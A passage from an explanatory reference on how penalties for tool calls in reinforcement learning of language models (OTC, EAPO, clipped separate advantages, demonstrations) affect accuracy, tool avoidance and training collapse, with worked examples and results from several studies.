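(The F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.) The researchers report 18 per cent fewer calls overall, but on this model the entire reduction came from the search questions.

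In a test of different penalty strengths, a moderate β improved accuracy and a very large β reduced it. For roughly the first 25 training steps, β made little difference, because the model was still often wrong and the formula kept the charge low. This supports the design, but it would take a run with the full charge from the first step, and without the forced tool-free answers, to show what an early charge would have done.

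For one extra call, OTC multiplies the reward by 0.87. EAPO's factor is higher than that only if fewer than about a fifth of the answers are correct. In the guessing example, where about 70 per cent are wrong, EAPO's factor for the search is 0.81, so the model would still learn to guess.

As a side effect, the formula also reduces the penalty for a badly formatted answer when it multiplies the answer's reward of −1 by a factor below 1. On an easy question, a badly formatted answer with many tool calls is therefore penalized less than one with few.

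### When every answer is correct

Conditional charges remove the problem with failed groups, but a similar one remains in groups where every answer is correct. If the eight answers from the example were all correct and each call cost c, the scores would again run from +1.34 to −1.34. A correct answer with three calls would get a negative score, which normally marks a mistake. Fang and Sun call this sign reversal.

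The push against tool calls is less dangerous in groups where every answer is correct than in failed groups. If the model can answer correctly without calls, the developer wants them discouraged. If it drops so many calls that some answers in the group become wrong, the correct answers with calls gain positive scores again. Failed groups have no comparable mechanism for restoring the calls.

Large scores can still make training unstable. If seven correct answers make one call and the eighth makes two, the eighth gets −2.65 however small the penalty. Fang and Sun trained a model with a penalty only on correct answers, and only for questions where more than 20 per cent of the answers were correct. The gradient exploded near step 1,100 and training collapsed.

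Their remedy is to compute one score for accuracy, A_acc, and another for efficiency, A_eff, and to limit the second before adding it:

A = A_acc + 0.9 · clip(A_eff, ±(0.99 · |A_acc| + 0.0001))

The second term applies only to correct answers. In a group with some wrong answers, a correct one keeps at least about 11 per cent of its positive accuracy score, so its score almost never becomes negative. If every answer in the group is correct, A_acc is zero and the efficiency term contributes at most 0.00009.

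The comparison below, also made for this reference, applies each method to the example's eight answers and gives the score of an answer with three calls.

| Method | All eight wrong | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same charge for every call | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| OTC, with at most four calls | 0 | −1.30 |
| EAPO, with β = 1 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Separate, limited scores | 0 | −0.00009 |

The last method almost removes the penalty for tool calls on questions the model has mastered, where a penalty makes the most sense. Nearly all the pressure to make fewer calls must therefore come from questions the model gets right only some of the time. That pressure was still enough to cut the calls Fang and Sun's 7B model made on simple word problems from 0.83 per question to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 per cent.

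A direct comparison on a 1.5B model gave these results on two years of the same competition:

| Training | 2024: correct | 2024: calls | 2025: correct | 2025: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.7% | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Charge inside the reward | 30.0% | 0.33 | 20.0% | 0.27 |
| Separate, limited scores | 33.3% | 0.50 | 26.7% | 0.70 |

Fang and Sun conclude that the penalty for tool calls inside the reward suppressed calls too much and damaged accuracy. Calls did fall sharply, but the evidence that accuracy fell is thin. The differences are one or two problems out of 30, and on the 2024 problems the model with this penalty did better than the one without it.

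Their error analysis also shows a drawback of charging for tool calls. Among the errors they classified on hard problems, the share in which the model should have used a tool but didn't rose from 8 to 27 per cent. One of these errors was on a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile. A few lines of code would have solved the problem, but the model tried to work out the winning positions by hand, made a mistake at three tokens and inferred a false pattern from it.

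In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also train accuracy and efficiency as separate objectives, in a model that works with images. They report that the rate of tool calls fell from 98 to 2 per cent. They tried weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on efficiency, and 0.15 did at least as well as the others on all five benchmarks. With a weight of zero, the method is ordinary GRPO, which did worse.

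A call rate of 2 per cent could mean good judgement or tool avoidance, which can be distinguished only by the model's accuracy. As a further check, Fang and Sun switched the tools off. Their charged model then solved 4.8 percentage points more of the 2024 competition problems than the uncharged one, so it had learned to do some of the work itself and had not simply stopped calling tools.

### Models that drop tools without a charge

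A model can stop using tools even when there is no penalty for calling them. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models only for the final answer, and the models came to avoid tools. Before this training, an 8B model made more calls than a much larger one, but it chose simpler or redundant functions, and its calls often failed. Calls that fail often enough lower the expected reward by themselves, so the model does better by avoiding them.

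Models can stop calling tools very quickly. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, one run without penalties went from 2.5 tool calls per answer to none by the seventh training step. One of the study's two models made no calls over 520 steps, while the other kept using tools in about 14 per cent of its answers.

The model's prior skill with the tool probably explains much of this difference. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained older and newer versions of a model to zoom in on parts of an image. The older version, which had little prior skill with the tool, reacted strongly to changes in the reward, while the newer version, which already knew how to zoom, behaved similarly under all the rewards.

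*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies another cause in how GRPO assigns credit. Every part of an answer gets the same score, so a search that found the right page counts as a mistake if the model later makes an arithmetic error. These misjudgements don't balance out, because failed answers tend to contain more tool use. A model that gets an error message usually tries again, and each retry adds another call to an answer that is likely to fail.

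The study analyses a version of GRPO that weights each answer by its number of turns, where a turn is one stretch of text between tool results. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes. The total score that falls on tool-call tokens is proportional to

m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct answers and m₋ is the same average in wrong ones. If wrong answers contain more, the total is negative, even when most answers are correct.

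For example, suppose six of eight answers are correct, each with two turns and 20 tool-call tokens per turn. The two wrong answers each have four turns and 40 tool-call tokens per turn. Correct answers account for 12 of the 20 turns, so the mean reward across turns is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Correct answers score +0.82 and wrong ones −1.22. The tool-call tokens in correct answers contribute 240 × 0.82 = +196, and those in wrong answers contribute 320 × (−1.22) = −392. The total for tool calls is −196, even though three quarters of the answers are correct.

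Giving long answers more weight in the update makes this worse, because long answers are more often failures with many retries. In the study, this weighting turned a positive total negative in 73.6 per cent of batches.

However, the total doesn't determine what the model will do. In the main experiment, a 3B model kept calling tools about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. Its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. A 1.5B model trained with another method, ReTool, drifted towards answering without tools. The same kind of credit may therefore reduce the quality of tool calls in one case and their number in another.

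An action cost adds to both effects. Wrong answers with many retries already score badly, and a penalty on every call would lower their scores further.

### Avoidance and collapse

Tool training also fails in ways that have little to do with avoiding calls. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on 300 tasks that need several tools. Its performance suddenly dropped to almost zero. The model had begun to mix up the special markers that open a tool call and end a message, until many of its outputs were just an opening marker followed immediately by an ending marker.

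The model could still use tools, and it performed fairly well in tests with a different format for tool calls. The training had also strengthened the markers for making these calls, so the model hadn't learned that calls weren't worth making.

A developer who tracks only the number of successful calls could mistake this collapse for avoidance. The content of the answers distinguishes them:

| Failure | What the answers look like | Where it occurred |
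|---|---|---|
| Tool avoidance | Complete answers with few or no calls | *MENTOR*, *ParaVT* |
| Declining call quality | As many calls as before, but more of them fail | *When Credit Turns Against Tools* |
| Confused markers | Broken or empty calls, reward near zero | Hao and colleagues |
| Exploding gradient | Sudden breakdown of training | Fang and Sun, with a charge |

Only the last of these cases involved a penalty for tool calls, and the problem there was the size of the scores. Removing the penalty would not fix confused markers. If a developer saw the number of calls fall and added a bonus for calling, the bonus might strengthen the faulty marker further.

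### Demonstrations

The remedies above change how the penalty for a tool call is counted in the score, but none produces a first successful call. Developers can supply one by training the model to imitate examples of good tool use before reinforcement learning starts. In GEP-PG on Mountain Car, the learner likewise received successful episodes before it began learning from the reward.

Chen and colleagues gave their models 10,000 such examples. When they left this stage out, the F1 score of the 7B model on one set of search questions fell from 54.1 to 32.7, by far the largest drop in their tests. The number of searches hardly changed, at about two per question, so the demonstrations had taught the model to search better rather than more often. When they instead removed the penalty on tool calls, the number of searches rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and the F1 score fell slightly, to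 51.2.

Hao and colleagues found that training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning kept their 1.5B model from collapsing. A 1.7B model still collapsed in some runs, although it performed much better before it did. Alternating between demonstrations and reinforcement learning was more stable, but the models did worse with unfamiliar formats and content.

Exact imitation can be too strict for a small model. When Choi and colleagues rewarded a model for reproducing a larger model's sequence of tool calls, it made more and more invalid calls. Their alternative rewards the model for using the same set of tools as the larger one, in any order, and for making only calls that run without errors. A 1.5B model averaged 9.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks with this reward, compared with 6.7 per cent with a reward for the final answer only.

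The reward component for error-free calls implicitly penalizes calling tools. As the formula is written, an answer with no calls has no failed calls, so it earns this component automatically, while any call risks losing it. The component for matching the larger model's tools has to outweigh this risk.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* stores the model's own tool calls from correct answers as demonstrations and keeps training the model to reproduce them. It also raises the scores of tool-call tokens when their average is negative, and compares answers to the same question with and without tools to decide which to favour. With all three changes, the 1.5B model's average on six benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 33.2 per cent. Removing any one of them lowered the average by about 3 points. Storing calls can't help a model that has never succeeded with a tool, because it has no successful calls to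 store.

Directly rewarding the model for calling tools is simpler but less selective. In *ParaVT*, a penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them, but many of its answers were still badly formatted. The study of zooming added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool. With this bonus, the tool helped the model answer more questions, but it also made the model get more questions wrong.

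These experiments mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, many of which had little practice with tools before training. A model that already calls tools competently will seldom produce a group without a success on ordinary questions, but is more likely to on the hardest ones, where a tool may be most useful.

### Charging for length

Developers also penalize long answers to save computing time. Chen and colleagues write that, in earlier studies, a uniform length penalty often harmed performance on harder problems, which need longer reasoning. As in the calculation with eight wrong answers, if every answer is wrong and each word is penalized, the shortest answer gets the best score, whatever the size of the penalty. The model can't avoid writing entirely, as it can avoid calling tools, but it can learn to guess early.

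### Deciding on tools before the model starts

Feng and colleagues limit which tools the model can use instead of changing its training. Before the model makes any call, other software ranks the available tools by how useful they seem for the task, and the method decides how many from the top of the list to provide. In a test with customer-service tasks, the model completed about as many tasks with an average of 4.4 tools for reading information as it did with seven.

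Because the model is never penalized for a call, the limit can't train it to avoid tools. But the software that sets the limit can make a similar mistake. Suppose a task needs two more tools, each with a cost of 0.1, and completing it is worth 1. The next tool alone doesn't complete the task, so a rule that considers only that tool would calculate a loss of 0.1 and stop, even though using both tools would bring a net gain of 0.8. Feng and colleagues therefore train their method to compare stopping now with the best result from any longer list.
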